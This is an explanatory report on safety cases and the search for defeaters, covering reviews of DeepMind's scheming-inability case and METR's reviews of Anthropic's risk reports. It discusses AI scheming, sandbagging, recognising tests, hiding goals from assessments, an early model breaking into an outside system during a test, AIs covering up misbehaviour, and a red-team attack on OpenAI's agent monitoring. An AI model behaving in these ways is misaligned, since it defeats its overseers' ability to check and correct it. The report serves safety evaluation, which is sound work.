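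Stock phrases also appear in real forms. Brandes looked at 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. In 18, no free text explained why the content broke the rule. The exact number is uncertain because a language model graded the statements, though Brandes checked its grades. Brandes didn't test whether answering the ten questions improves decisions.

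The formats that a person fills in have these fields for recording limits:

| Format | What the evidence does not show | Assumptions | Open doubts | Who looked for doubts | What would reopen the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-limit table | "Does not establish" | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Evidence-claim model | Limitation | Assumptions | No field | No field | No field |
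| Zhao's worksheet | Out of reach | No field | Gaps and next steps | No field | No field |
| Defeater Card | Limitations and residual risks | Underlying assumptions | Status | Human and automated contributors | Event or trigger |
| Huang's ledger | Reason a requirement is unmet | Validity assumptions | Unaddressed requirements | No field | Deployment, since any change needs a new entry |
| Brandes's questions | What the decision does not establish | What must stay true | Why the matter was unsettled | No field | Grounds for a challenge |

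Only the Defeater Card has a place for who looked for doubts, but it covers one doubt at a time. The company needs a single entry for the whole 3,000-test result. It could read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | The script found no destructive change in 2,940 of 3,000 test tasks. The other 60 have no final snapshot. |
| System tested | The model version, tools and memory planned for January, with the old account. |
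| What it shows | On tasks like these, the agent makes a destructive change in fewer than about 1 in 980 (95% upper bound). |
| What it does not show | How the agent behaves with a live password, with the new account, or when it sees no sign of a test. Whether it leaks passwords or writes insecure code. Whether it can complete 10,000 tasks without a destructive change. |
| Assumptions | The tasks are independent. The missing snapshots have nothing to do with what the agent did. |
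| Doubts removed | *The script might miss damage outside the files named in the task, or in the database.* It now compares the whole machine and reads the test database. Engineers planted 80 destructive changes of eight kinds, and it found all 80. |
| Doubts open | *No task included a live password*, but about 500 real ones will. *The agent may have recognised the tests.* *Many tasks may be near copies*; if only 300 are really different, the bound is about 1 in 100. *The agent may have caused the missing snapshots* by damaging those machines. |
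| Who looked for doubts | Two engineers who built the tests, for one day each, and a security engineer from another team, for three hours. One of the test engineers is also responsible for the January release. Nobody from outside the company. |
| What would reopen the entry | A new model version, tool or permission. A destructive change in real use. A planted change that the script misses. |

Each entry is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong. The 60 tasks with missing snapshots are a good place to start, because "no destructive change in 3,000 tasks" would have hidden them. If the agent damaged the machine in all 60, it failed in 2% of the tests, and at that rate it would make 200 destructive changes over the 10,000 real tasks. Repeating the 60 tasks would help, but the agent may act differently the second time, so an engineer should first look for logs from the original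 machines.

Zhu and Chang suggest that, before relying on a format, people check whether an independent reader can predict its verdicts. The company could test this entry in the same way by giving it to an engineer who hasn't worked on the case and asking which claims the 3,000 tests support. If she answers that the agent is safe with live passwords, the entry has failed, even if it looks complete. She should also notice that three people spent less than three working days in total looking for doubts, so having only four still open is weak evidence that there are no others.

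## What did outside reviewers find in published AI safety cases?

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers then spent three months using Assurance 2.0 to look for faults in the case, and published the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

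DeepMind's argument has two premises. To do severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of what it is and where it is running. And Gemini lacks at least one of these. If $H$ is severe harm, $S$ is stealth and $A$ is situational awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow S \land A, \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H.$$

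The conclusion follows from the premises, and DeepMind only has to show that Gemini lacks one of the two abilities. As evidence, DeepMind cites Gemini's results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

DeepMind also listed its own doubts, some of them about oversight. A model might act faster than people can check, get more chances to do harm than an employee, or write code that no reviewer can understand. Its developer might also watch it less closely than it would watch an employee, because there is too much AI-written code to review or close oversight costs money. Other doubts were about the tests. They might be too hard or too specific, or might understate the model's abilities (for example, because of sandbagging), and they compared the model with very few people.

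### What the outsiders added

The reviewers each worked about one day a week, for a total of about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Two of the outside reviewers went through every step of DeepMind's argument, taking one branch each, and then criticised each other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. These counts depend on how people separate one doubt from another, and one of DeepMind's defeaters appears twice, but the reviewers clearly found a good deal that DeepMind's own list left out.

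Two of the new defeaters are reasons to doubt the premise that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. A model with only stealth might find everything it needs to know in its prompt, and a model with only situational awareness might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough, the premise becomes $H \Rightarrow S \lor A$, and DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both.

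Other new doubts were about what DeepMind had tested. The reviewers modeled a realistic deployment with eleven parts, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who review the output. DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. The other parts can supply abilities that the language model lacks. Memory can build up knowledge over many sessions, and software that divides a job into small steps can make each step of a harmful plan look harmless.

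The top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also much broader than the argument. It didn't mention scheming or define severe harm. It didn't specify who would use the model either, so "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

It is hard to tell how much the method contributed to these findings. All six reviewers had first read the case separately and written down their doubts, and their combined notes already contained many of the later findings. They had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which informed this first reading, but the reviewers who spotted the most had more experience of AI and safety work. When the reviewers returned to their first notes after the structured analysis, they found a few important points they had never developed, such as that the case covers whether the model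 could scheme but not whether it would.

No second team assessed the same case in the usual way, by adding up the favourable results, so the review can't show that looking for defeaters led to a better judgement. Bloomfield also had an interest in the outcome because he helped develop the review's method.

### Failing a test and lacking an ability

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They reported their answers in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the results overlapped.

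| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| It does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| It fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| It lacks enough situational awareness to do severe harm | Weak |

The evidence shows what happened in the tests better than it shows what the model can do in use. A failed test is the reassuring result here, but a model can fail for many reasons. It might use the tools badly or stop too early, even if it can correctly identify the environment it is in.

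The eleven situational awareness tests also overlapped. In nine of them, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as one that has it. Eleven independent failures would then multiply the odds that the model lacks it by $2^{11} = 2{,}048$, while three would multiply them by only $2^3 = 8$.

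The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In one, the model has to hide traces of its actions, and in the other, it has to get forbidden content past a monitor. The reviewers counted two other tests as weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

### Two accidents as counterexamples

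In its safety case, DeepMind argues that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the stealthiest employees. DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion and offered two examples against the claim.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both disasters, a change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone needing to hide anything.

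The CrowdStrike failure refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because the firm lost much less than $1 billion, and the reviewers' own definition of severe harm was a loss above that amount, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both failures were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage. An accident shows that one bad change can get through and do enormous damage, but a saboteur has to find such a change on purpose. But a model that writes thousands of changes gets many attempts, and a sabotaged update can look the same as a careless one. The examples therefore remove one reason for thinking that Gemini couldn't do severe harm, although they don't show that it could.

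### Arguing against the case as a whole

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. Showing this is easier than showing that the system is dangerous.

- **The tests can't support the claim.** DeepMind doesn't rule out sandbagging, and its tests observe behaviour while the claim is about an ability. The reviewers add that systems able to do severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, it would take about three billion clean tests to show this.
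- **Oversight may not work.** The case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work or how quickly they can stop it. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, and human reviewers get tired or start to trust the model too much.
- **Testing the product is not enough.** The case doesn't show how DeepMind controls changes between versions, or how it protects its test software from a model that may be helping to write that software.

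Some of these objections would apply to any developer's model. For example, DeepMind could not have answered the one-in-a-billion objection by testing more carefully, so that objection doesn't help distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which Leveson recommends as a remedy for the developer's confirmation bias. But people who look only for faults can end up with too little confidence in a system.

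The reviewers also judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They said the case was unusually explicit about its structure and uncertainties, and that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Accepting doubts without estimating the risk

DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected its safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual doubts. They objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

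Even a rough estimate would have been informative. DeepMind's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm. Suppose this means 95% confidence, and any one of the ten doubts would defeat the claim if true. The sum-of-doubts bound then guarantees 95% only if the ten probabilities add up to 5% or less, an average of 0.5% each. It is hard to be that sure, for instance, that no developer will ever relax its oversight to save money.

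The reviewers did not state their own overall confidence in the case because it had not passed the soundness check, which comes first in Assurance 2.0. A manager who still has to make a decision would learn from the review that the case is incomplete, but not how worried to be about the gaps.

### A robotics company considers a coding agent

Two of the reviewers later looked at a similar decision from the customer's side. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) described a fictional company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier coding agent to write product code. They considered the risk that the agent might scheme, drawing on DeepMind's case and the review of it.

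In the part of the case about overseeing the agent's code, the reviewers withdrew the inherited justification for relying on oversight. They also raised three doubts about timing in the claim that the company could take the agent down. First, there may be a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it. Second, the model's abilities may grow during the period the claim covers. Third, some of the agent's code may already be in products the company has shipped.

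More tests of the agent would do little to resolve the last of these doubts. A robot in a customer's factory keeps running the agent's code after RobotCorp has switched the agent off, so the company would need a way to trace and replace that code.

The trial was mainly about whether the person who approves the agent understands the safety case. This person makes a claim of the form "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", and supports it by showing that they can explain the case, use it to reason and make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They also keep a register of what they don't understand and whether it matters. They treat any unease about the case as a possible sign of a defeater that nobody has yet put into words.

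Barrett and colleagues found that working through these steps changed the decision and the system as well as the safety case. But nobody took the tests of understanding they designed. The people who judged the method had also invented the company and written its safety case. A real customer would have an extra difficulty, because frontier developers don't currently supply a safety case for the model that customers could use in their own.

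### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had much closer contact with a developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic shared its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions. METR rated the reasoning behind 15 claims and found significant issues with eight, though none that would overturn the report's main conclusion. Its ratings for the four central claims were:

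| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits and the safeguards make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

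The assessment found no dangerous goals, but this is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR wasn't sure whether it could have, and thought the model might have recognised the tests. METR also criticised the evidence on the limits of the model's abilities, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

Doubt about one piece of evidence can spread to others. In one case, Anthropic reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that the report's other experiments contained errors.

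Most of METR's review is about specific doubts, but METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The record of incidents was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of the same model had broken into a real outside system during a test in January. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the break-in. Anthropic found the transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the break-in happened during a test. But the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence when nobody knows how many the search missed.

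In October METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat tools for observing AIs as critical to security. If agents can hide what they do, the record of misbehaviour will understate the risk, and one way to investigate this is to attack the monitoring. Later that month METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Such an attack tests monitoring much as planting destructive changes tests a checking script, but it doesn't show how often real agents have escaped notice.

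METR's other reviews assess whether a conclusion is true separately from whether it is well supported. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In November, METR reviewed the same section in Anthropic's August 2026 report and agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

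Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims completeness, stating that its "threat modeling is sufficient", but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

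METR had less access when it reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

### Should developers publish the evidence?

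Readers of an outside review have to trust the reviewer as well as the developer. METR saw a large amount of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check how it interpreted the redacted evidence.

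Ajeya Cotra had argued against this kind of reliance on private judgement in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She works on METR's investigations but was giving her own views. She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather outside investigators form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

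She expects three benefits. Competing companies would learn enough about each other's safety measures to test them. Scientists outside the companies, who have much less to gain from going faster, could take part in setting standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra's hypotheses have much in common with defeaters, and "the model recognises the tests" could be either. But an investigator who starts from a hypothesis about the risk can look anywhere for evidence about it, while a reviewer of a safety case may spend months on an argument that the developer chose.

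Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is also the main argument against publishing everything, because if faster development is dangerous, publishing such information could increase the risk that the evidence is meant to assess. The reviewers of DeepMind's case suggest that a developer should at least disclose that the extra evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. METR did much the same in November by publishing a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such disclosure helps readers see where the gaps are, but they still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves.

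Even full publication would let readers check only a reviewer's reasoning, not whether the reviewer is well calibrated, which none of these reviews could test. "Very low but not negligible" gives no probability to score, and a year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Smaller claims are easier to score. In March METR complained that Anthropic's report contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. If a future report gave a probability of success for each of fifty such tasks, outsiders could run the tasks and compare the results with the predictions.

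## What has the search for defeaters found in engineering practice, and at what cost?

Engineers have used eliminative argumentation on real systems, and a few have published what they found and how long it took, though they counted different things. Doubts can turn out to be unfounded, so a long list of them may contain few real flaws. Finding and fixing real flaws makes a system safer, but it doesn't always improve a team's calibration. Suppose a team is 80% confident in claims that turn out to be true 80% of the time. If it then fixes several faults, and such claims become true 90% of the time but its confidence rises to 99%, its systems are safer but the team has become overconfident.

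### 105 doubts about a particle accelerator

The most detailed study covers the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre ring-shaped particle accelerator. A single beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, and a stray beam can damage the machine. A protection system uses about 4,000 monitors around the ring to detect problems. If something goes wrong, it has to steer the beams out of the ring and into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds.

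*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes an eliminative case for the claim that this system protects the collider from stray beams. Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company specialising in assurance cases, wrote the case with a doctoral student. They worked from public documents, including technical reports, scientific papers and a doctoral thesis. The collider had already been running for years, so they reconstructed why its designers trusted the protection system.

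The finished case has 506 elements, of which 105 are defeaters. One claim is that part of the system will take less than 100 microseconds to pass on the order to remove the beam. One defeater of this claim is that damage to the signal loop might block the order. The answer is that a damaged loop carries no signal, which the system treats as an order to remove the beam.

The team sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the sorting:

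| What the public documents do | Team's count | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the doubt and its remedy precisely | 13 | 23 |
| Describe the doubt, but the remedy is not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| Address the risk without spelling it out | 24 | 14 |
| Do not explore the scenario | 6 | 3 |
| Leave the risk without a remedy | 9 | 7 |
| Nothing needed, because the doubt is not a significant risk | 3 | 1 |

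The study's main finding is the ten doubts that remained in the fourth and fifth rows. Those rows originally held fifteen, but five moved elsewhere once CERN explained its safeguards or pointed to other documents. CERN's experts confirmed that the remaining ten were relevant and that the public documents did not detail them, but this doesn't show that they were flaws CERN had missed. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report on the same case by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, says that the ten "expose unmitigated risks", which is more than the later study supports. Neither report describes any change CERN made to the machine as a result.

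Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, or 94%. The team had listed two of the other six but set them aside as irrelevant. It had written three more as claims, which CERN's experts turned into defeaters. Only one was new. The experts were commenting on a finished case instead of drawing up their own list, and the 108 exclude any doubt that neither group thought of. If there were 50 of these, the team would have found only 65%. None of the doubts that the team marked as relevant turned out to be irrelevant, but "relevant" includes doubts that CERN's designers had answered long before.

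Through the search, the team also learned how parts of the system depend on each other. Each author had taken one subsystem. The one who covered beam removal could show that the absorbers would withstand a beam of normal density, but keeping the density normal depended on another subsystem. The doubt about density stayed open until the team linked it to the part of the case about the monitors. The team made six such links, each of which answered a defeater or supported a claim just beneath one.

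The case took 91.9 working days, including time spent learning about the protection system but not the CERN experts' time. That is roughly nine days for each of the ten undocumented doubts. Viger and colleagues call the cost negligible beside the roughly $200 million that CERN spent on the protection system, and at an assumed $1,000 a day it would be about 0.05% of that. They did not compare elimination with any other method, so it is unclear what else 92 days of work could have found. The cost would be harder to dismiss for an AI agent, because new model versions may force the company to redo part of the case several times a year.

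The people who wrote the study had an interest in a good result. Critical Systems Labs makes Socrates, the software the team used to build the case. The three CERN experts whom Millet and colleagues thank for reviewing the case also co-wrote the 2025 study.

### A different question at BlackBerry QNX

BlackBerry QNX's experience is better evidence that looking for defeaters exposes real flaws. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company's first eliminative case for its operating system uncovered more than twenty problems that six earlier cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others required changes that would take time.

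One problem concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years, the company asked programmers whether they followed the rule. They said yes, and a random audit was consistent with their answer. In 2018 the company asked whether anyone could think of a time when they hadn't. Some programmers said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, they didn't always publish new results for the revised version. This had bothered them for some time but hadn't seemed serious enough to report.

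The company found another problem by questioning whether its list of safety-related bugs reached customers on time. The list went out regularly but was sometimes late, so managers began to measure the delay.

Hobbs admits that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he gives as examples, but says that they had not. He was describing his own company's work, and nobody repeated the old method on the 2018 product, so it might also have found some of the twenty. The new question may also have mattered more than the new kind of case. The company with the coding agent could test this easily. It could ask each engineer in its pilot to describe a command that they approved without reading, instead of asking whether they reviewed every command.

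The change also meant that QNX had to prepare only one version of each case, instead of a diagram for the auditors and a Bayesian network for its own safety engineers.

In 2020, Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs published a broader report on their experience using elimination on four automotive systems, two rail systems and one industrial control system. According to Viger and colleagues, Diemert and Joyce report that the method increases confidence and helps independent assessors, but they present these lessons informally and the complete cases are not public. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the systems warrant it, and engineers would also report greater confidence if the method had made them overconfident.

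### What practitioners use

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners who had contributed to real assurance cases. Their most common ways of assessing confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist, all of which they preferred to numerical methods. The obstacles they described to using confidence methods included extra work, poor guidance, results that depend on who does the assessment, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. Hobbs warns that a calculation can turn rough guesses such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" into a figure as precise as 78.73662772635%.

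The interviewees had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Millet and colleagues had tracked how quickly new defeaters appeared in the CERN case, but they used this to judge when they understood the machine well enough to question CERN's experts, which is much easier than deciding when to declare a system safe.

The 19 interviewees were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could easily reach them. Since Diemert works for Critical Systems Labs, the sample may make defeaters look more popular than they are. One interviewee's firm had found 25 new problems by looking for defeaters. That firm may well be QNX, so this shouldn't count as a second success unless someone confirms that it is a different firm.

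### Doubts written by language models

A team can also ask a language model to suggest doubts. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) examined 171 AI-generated defeaters for the CERN case and a case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

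Reviewers also scored each defeater from 0 to 2 for how well it explained what the flaw was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. A useless defeater might suggest that some factor somewhere undermines one of the claims. A better one would point out that the case ignores wrong readings from the car's sensors and name the claim this affects. In slides on the same work, also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reports that about 52% of the defeaters were concrete on all three points and about 5% were beyond repair. The developers confirmed at most about half of the concrete defeaters, even assuming that every defeater they confirmed was concrete, so a defeater can be specific without being right.

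In a second test, eight practitioners used the model while working on assurance cases, and added about 32% of the defeaters it suggested to the cases. About 23% of the defeaters in this test came only from people and 30% only from the model, which suggests that each can find doubts the other misses. But adding a doubt to a case doesn't show that the system has the flaw. Critical Systems Labs, whose staff took part in the research, has since added the feature to Socrates.

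The reviewers often disagreed about how good a defeater was. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree, $p_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the cruise control case, two reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of 75 explanations of why a flaw mattered (56%). Both gave the top mark to most explanations, so they would have agreed on 57% by chance, and kappa was about −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44.

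Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters that the two reviewers had marked alike, and tested it on others on which the reviewers had mostly disagreed. They report an average score of 0.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The program scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately, so the 0.84 seems to count a mark as correct if either reviewer gave it, which makes a high score easier to reach. When the reviewers marked how well 50 of the CERN defeaters stated the flaw, one gave 23 top marks and the other gave 42. A program that gave all 50 the top mark would therefore match at least one reviewer at least 42 times. The trained program nearly did this, giving 47 top marks.

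The program scores how well someone has written a doubt, not whether the flaw it describes is real. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's objection that this line of research treats hazards and failures as defeaters, when a defeater is a flaw in the argument. On this view, asking a model for generic defeaters may not replace ordinary safety analysis.

Language models can also review a whole case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models assess four published assurance cases on criteria such as whether the evidence supports the claims. With three kinds of prompt and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews. DeepSeek-R1 found that the case for a drug pump included no evidence for the claim that the pump prevents overdoses. Other reviews cited parts of a case that didn't exist, or missed duplicate labels that the models were instructed to find.

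The four models gave the cases similar average ratings, but they agreed with each other less often than they would by chance in nine of the twelve combinations of criterion and prompt. Yu and colleagues had no list of the cases' real flaws to compare the reviews with, so one of them rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was. The team concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Much stronger models have appeared since and would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it would still be hard to tell how many flaws they miss without a list of known ones.

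Other research on language models has the same gap. The slides *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) cover 14 papers and theses, eight of which test how well the proposed use works. Those eight tested a model's knowledge of notation, checked whether it could reproduce something a person had written, or compared models and prompts. Reproducing people's doubts is a poor test of a model's ability to find defeaters, because a model is most useful when it finds a real flaw that people missed.

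### Padded lists, dismissed doubts and lost time

A team that wants its case to look thorough can fill it with easy doubts. Diemert and colleagues heard that people sometimes just reword claims as defeaters, so that "the backup works" becomes "unless the backup doesn't work". A language model makes this padding easier to produce and harder to spot, because it can write hundreds of doubts that sound specific. A manager who sees that the team has refuted 150 doubts may become more confident in the system, even if all 150 were trivial. Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, since a false doubt leads to too much caution and not to false confidence. That is true of each doubt separately, but not necessarily of many refuted doubts together.

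A reviewer can guard against this by writing down her own doubts before reading the team's list, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case did. If the list omits her most serious doubts, its length should not reassure her.

Teams can also dismiss real doubts. The CERN study offers a little direct evidence of this. It set aside only three doubts as irrelevant and was wrong about two of them. No harm followed, because CERN had dealt with both, as shown in public documents that the study had not consulted. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that a team must either refute a doubt with an argument or openly accept the risk. This gives a reviewer some reasoning to challenge, but it helps only if she has the time and knowledge to do so.

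Time limits how many defeaters engineers can check. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each of the 171 AI-generated defeaters would need 28.5 hours, or about 40 minutes for each one that the developers confirmed. That time is well spent if some of the confirmed defeaters are serious, but the study did not report how serious they were. A full outside review takes much longer, and the one of DeepMind's case took about four person-months. One way to save time is to start with the defeaters that would do the most damage if true.

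A careful search can also leave so many doubts open that nobody knows what to decide. QNX dealt with this by sending its certification body thirteen "concession requests" for the problems it couldn't fix immediately. In each request, the company named the rule it was not fully meeting, set out a plan to fix the problem, and promised regular progress reports.

The company with the coding agent could do the same. It could release the agent in January for tasks without a live password and hold back the 500 or so tasks with one until the doubt about passwords has been reported on. Its record would state that the doubt is still open, who is responsible for it, and when they must report.

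## Do people judge their confidence better when they list reasons for doubt?

The industrial studies had no comparison groups, and none measured how often people were right when they said they were confident. Psychologists have measured this many times, mostly with quiz questions, because a quiz gives them dozens of answers they can mark the same day. In their experiments, writing down reasons for doubt sometimes reduced overconfidence. A formal method that intelligence agencies use to eliminate hypotheses mostly did not improve people's judgement.

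### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask people many questions, record how confident they are in each answer, and group the answers by stated confidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, give these as typical results from earlier experiments:

| Stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | about 75% |
| 100% | about 80% |

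The simplest measure of overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share correct. It can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much confidence in some answers and too little in others. The calibration score, where 0 is perfect, avoids this by squaring the gap at each confidence level and averaging the results, with more weight on the levels people used most.

Neither measure rewards someone for knowing more. The Brier score does, because it compares each stated probability $p$ with what happened, $x$, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

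$$\text{Brier score} = \text{average of } (p - x)^2.$$

Lower is better. Suppose an engineer at the company with the coding agent gives 90% to each of ten claims, and seven come true. Her score is

$$\frac{7 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 3 \times (0.9-0)^2}{10} = 0.25,$$

which is what she would have scored by saying 50% every time. If she had said 70% for each claim, her score would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is her calibration score, $(0.9-0.7)^2$. To get well below 0.21, she would have to know which claims were likely to fail. For example, giving 95% to the seven true claims and 20% to the three false ones would score about 0.014.

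### Writing down reasons against an answer

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they look for reasons to support the answer they have chosen. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions in the usual way, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They then answered ten more, but first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. The researchers could use the results of 68 people:

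| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Calibration score | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

The volunteers improved a lot without being told how well they were doing. But most of their remaining overconfidence was in answers they were at least 90% sure of, and developers usually need to be that sure of a safety claim.

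The second experiment tested which kind of reason mattered. Each of 200 volunteers answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then stated their confidence. The table compares each group with its own results on the first 30 questions:

| Reasons written | People analysed | Overconfidence | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the answer | 66 | 9.8 to 9.4 points | 0.020 to 0.018 |
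| One against it | 55 | 7.4 to 5.2 points | 0.015 to 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 to 5.7 points | 0.012 to 0.006 |

Only the group that wrote a reason against its answer improved its calibration significantly, and its fall in overconfidence was not statistically significant. People often cite this experiment as showing that contrary reasons help and supporting reasons don't. The claim about supporting reasons is well supported. But the group that wrote one reason of each kind improved its calibration score by 0.006, the same as the group that wrote only contrary reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence that contrary reasons work only on their own. However, when Koriat and colleagues then asked 44 more people to write a reason for each answer before choosing, they found no improvement.

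People also found contrary reasons hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people who had to write one wrote mostly or only supporting reasons, so the table includes only the other 55. The improvement was still significant with those eleven included. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one. Something similar happens in safety cases when a team rewords its claims as defeaters.

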